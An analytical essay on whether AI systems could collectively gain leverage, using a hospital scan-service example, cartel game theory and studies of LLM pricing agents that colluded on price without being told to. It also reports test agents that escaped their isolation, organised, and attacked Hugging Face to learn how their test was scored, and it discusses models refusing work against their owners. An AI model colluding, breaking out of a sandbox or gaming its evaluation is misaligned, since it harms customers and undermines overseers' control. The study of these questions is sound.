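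Strong competition limits how far anyone can exploit such a position. Ingham and Lovett give the example of a worker in a perfectly competitive labour market, who would quit if the employer tried to impose a dress code. When leaving is costly, the employer can insist, just as a scan service can charge more when switching is expensive.

So a structure can put people in a weak position and let whoever they deal with take advantage of it. That doesn't give power to AI systems as a group. Nineteenth-century weavers needed access to looms, but the loom owners held the power.

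### Three routes to joint action

AI systems or their owners could come to act together in three ways:

- **Agreement:** they exchange messages and settle on a plan.
- **Tacit coordination:** they exchange no messages, but each watches what the others do and responds to it.
- **Choosing alike:** they make the same choice because they have similar training or values, without watching one another.

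Suppose all four scan services have stopped work, and someone tells one of them that the other three have started again. If it stopped as part of an agreement or in response to its rivals, it will probably start again too, but the news should make no difference if it stopped because it objects to the work.

Services that object to the work can block the hospitals without coordinating. But they gain leverage only if they would resume the work in return for something, so a service that will never estimate a child's age gains none.

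### What holds a cartel together

Suppose the four services agree to charge each hospital 0.4 a year, which brings them 40 in total, or 10 each. If one secretly charges slightly less, all 100 hospitals move to it and it makes nearly 40 that year. The other three then abandon the agreement, and competition keeps everyone's profit at 0 from then on. Economists call the threat of this response a grim trigger.

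Let δ be how much a service values a unit of next year's profit compared with a unit of this year's:

- **Keeping the agreement** is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − δ).
- **Breaking it** is worth almost 40 this year and nothing afterwards.

The agreement holds if 10 ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 40, which means δ must be at least 0.75. Keeping the agreement is worth 50 when δ is 0.8, so no service will break it, but 33.3 when δ is 0.7, so every service gains by breaking it. With n services the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so it is 0.5 for two services and 0.9 for ten.

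A stable company can easily meet a threshold of 0.75. A company that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a δ of 0.91. But if it also has a 20% chance each year of losing the market to a better system, its δ falls to 0.73 and the agreement fails. Fast progress in AI therefore makes cartels harder to keep together.

The threshold also depends on how quickly the services notice cheating and how much capacity they have. If the others take two years to notice a secret price cut, δ has to be at least 0.87. But if each service has room for only 36 hospitals, as in the earlier example, a cheat can make at most about 14, so the threshold falls to 0.3 and the services can more easily keep to their agreement.

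Stopping work to win a concession is harder than keeping prices high, because the services earn nothing while they wait. Suppose the hospitals will accept a price of 0.4 if all four services hold out for a year. Holding out is worth 10δ ÷ (1 − δ) to each service. If the hospitals offer one service 40 to resume work immediately, it will refuse only if its δ is at least 0.8. The hospitals would lose 80 in a year without AI, so they could afford to offer more.

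### When copies choose alike

A service has less to gain by cheating if the other three are likely to cheat at the same time. If all four cut their prices by the same small amount, they still share the hospitals equally, and each makes about 10 before the agreement collapses.

Let q be the probability that the other three make the same choice as this service. Otherwise they keep to the agreement. Cheating is then worth 10q + 40(1 − q), or 40 − 30q, and the agreement holds if:

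δ ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ (4 − 3q)

| Probability that the others choose alike (q) | Expected gain from cheating | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

When the services are certain to make the same choice, cheating earns each of them no more than the 10 it would have made anyway, so even a service that gave no weight to the future would have no reason to cheat.

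The calculation assumes that each service treats its own choice as a guide to what the others will do. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational. Those who reject it point out that one service's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so a service that considers only this year's profit does better by cheating, whatever the others do. Four copies that reasoned this way would all cheat. Similar copies are likely to make the same choice, but they could all choose to compete.

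Copies of the same AI system may make different choices when they work for rival companies. The companies give them different instructions and information, and language models usually generate text partly at random.

### Experiments with pricing agents

Language models can keep prices high without exchanging messages. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents control of two competing firms and told them to maximise long-run profit. Nobody mentioned coordination, but the agents soon charged more than they would have under competition. Their written plans cited price wars as a concern, and the wording of their instructions affected how high they set prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim this was the first experiment on whether such agents would collude by themselves.

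Most of the early experiments used copies of one program. Lee instead put models from four providers in charge of four firms that sold similar products. Each round, the agents saw the prices from the last 20 rounds and set new ones. The only other information they carried between rounds was a short plan and a note on what they had learned, which they wrote each round. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each.

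The competitive price in this market was 1.33, and the firms' joint profit would have been highest at 2.05. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. If competition then returned, each firm would make 0.08. By the same reasoning as for the scan services, a δ of about 0.54 is enough to make the price cut unprofitable over time. The figure is lower than 0.75 because the products differ, so a price cut attracts only some of the rivals' customers.

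Lee measured collusion as the share of a perfect cartel's extra profit that the firms earned. When all four firms used the same model, the share was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. But identical copies don't always manage to coordinate. The share was zero for GPT, whose agents never settled on a stable price and raised their prices so high that they lost customers.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. On average, mixed markets were not significantly more or less collusive than single-model markets. Only the mixture of all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to start with a high price and keep it, and markets that included it were more collusive than its models were in single-model markets. Markets that included Claude were less collusive by the same comparison, because Claude followed its rivals'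 price cuts. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so more capable models might behave differently. But Lee also describes another experiment with a similar result, in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired models from three providers in a market where firms choose how much to produce. Pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

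Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that some differences between agents mattered much more than others. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and were instructed to care about either long-term or immediate profit.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
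| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one older trial-and-error learner | 2% to 8% |

The fall from three agents to five fits the cartel calculation, in which members must be more patient as the cartel grows, but the rise from two agents to three does not. The larger model set a price and the smaller one followed it, which kept prices high. A hospital that buys from one advanced service and one basic one therefore shouldn't assume that they will compete.

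Keppo and colleagues' percentages can't be compared directly with Lee's, because in Lee's market even a perfect cartel would charge only 54% more than competing firms.

It is unclear whether telling the agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

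There is also some evidence from real markets, though it involves simpler pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

These experiments make tacit coordination on price plausible, but they are weaker evidence that AI systems as a group can hold power. The agents were following instructions to make money for a firm, which kept the profit. The experiments also didn't test whether agents would stop serving customers to win a concession, which the cartel calculation suggests is harder than coordinating on price.

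### Agents that organised themselves

AI agents have also organised a large joint action by exchanging messages. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment meant to isolate it from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and that about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

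One agent did much of the organising and assigned tasks to others, which often delegated parts of those tasks. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents developed shared signals for holding, vetoing or stopping a piece of work. This is close to Emerson's idea of an organised group, whose members have roles and enforce common rules.

The agents ran on more than one model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that an internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. But both models came from OpenAI, so the case doesn't show that rival companies' systems would work together.

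The agents coordinated by talking to one another, and many faced the same obstacle, a task that was impossible to complete as intended. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the conversation. The case is therefore evidence for the first route, agreement, but offers little evidence about whether isolated copies would act together just because they are alike.

The agents also made no demands and did not withhold work that people relied on. Emerson distinguished a coalition, which forms to control another actor, from a group that forms to achieve some other goal, and these agents' goal was to beat a test.

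METR's account has gaps. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity.

### Who would hold the leverage

Who holds the leverage depends on who could end a stoppage, and how much they can demand depends on what the hospitals would still have in the meantime. Suppose older versions of the AI models could do the work of 90 hospitals:

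| Cause of the stoppage | What the hospitals still have | Hospitals' loss | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company withdraws | Three other services | 0 | That company |
| Four companies withdraw as one | Human readers for 20 hospitals | 80 | The companies |
| The current AI models refuse, against their owners' wishes | Older models for 90 hospitals | 10 | The models, or owners who retrain them |
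| A government bans AI from reading scans | Human readers for 20 hospitals | 80 | The government |
| A chip supplier stops selling | Services running on existing chips | 0 at first | The supplier |
| A faulty update stops all four services | Human readers for 20 hospitals | 80 | Engineers who fix the fault |

The companies hold the leverage whether they form a cartel or their pricing agents keep prices high without being told to. In the second case, the gains may not go to the company whose agent caused the increase. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and won more customers. A regulator that fined only the company that led the increase could miss the companies that gained most from it.

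AI systems would hold leverage themselves only if they could refuse to work when their owners wanted them to, and could stop the owners from replacing them. In the table, they can threaten a loss of only 10 because the owners can bring back older models. The loss would be 80 if the older models also refused, or if the companies had deleted those models. Keeping an older version ready to run therefore limits the current version's leverage, provided the two don't share objections.

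The owners might also profit from a refusal they never planned. If all four services declined a type of scan, one company could retrain its system to accept it and charge a high price. The similarity of the systems would have caused the shortage, but the company would have leverage because it could end it. It would lose that leverage once the other three retrained their systems too.

A government can cause the full loss of 80 with a single order and end it with another. Unlike the cartel, it doesn't have to keep its members together. Ingham and Lovett argue that citizens can restrain such power if they can remove officials who abuse it and expect one another to help. Hospitals in a country without elections or independent courts would have much less protection.

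The chip supplier's leverage is mainly over the AI companies. If a tenth of the chips wear out each year and are not replaced, the services, which start with room for 143 hospitals, can still read every scan after three years. Human readers can cover the shortfall for about two more years. After six years, about 4 hospitals' worth of scans would go unread. The companies would be unable to expand or train larger models much sooner than that, so they would probably give in long before the hospitals lost any readings.

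When a faulty update stops all four services, nobody holds leverage unless someone can delay the repair.
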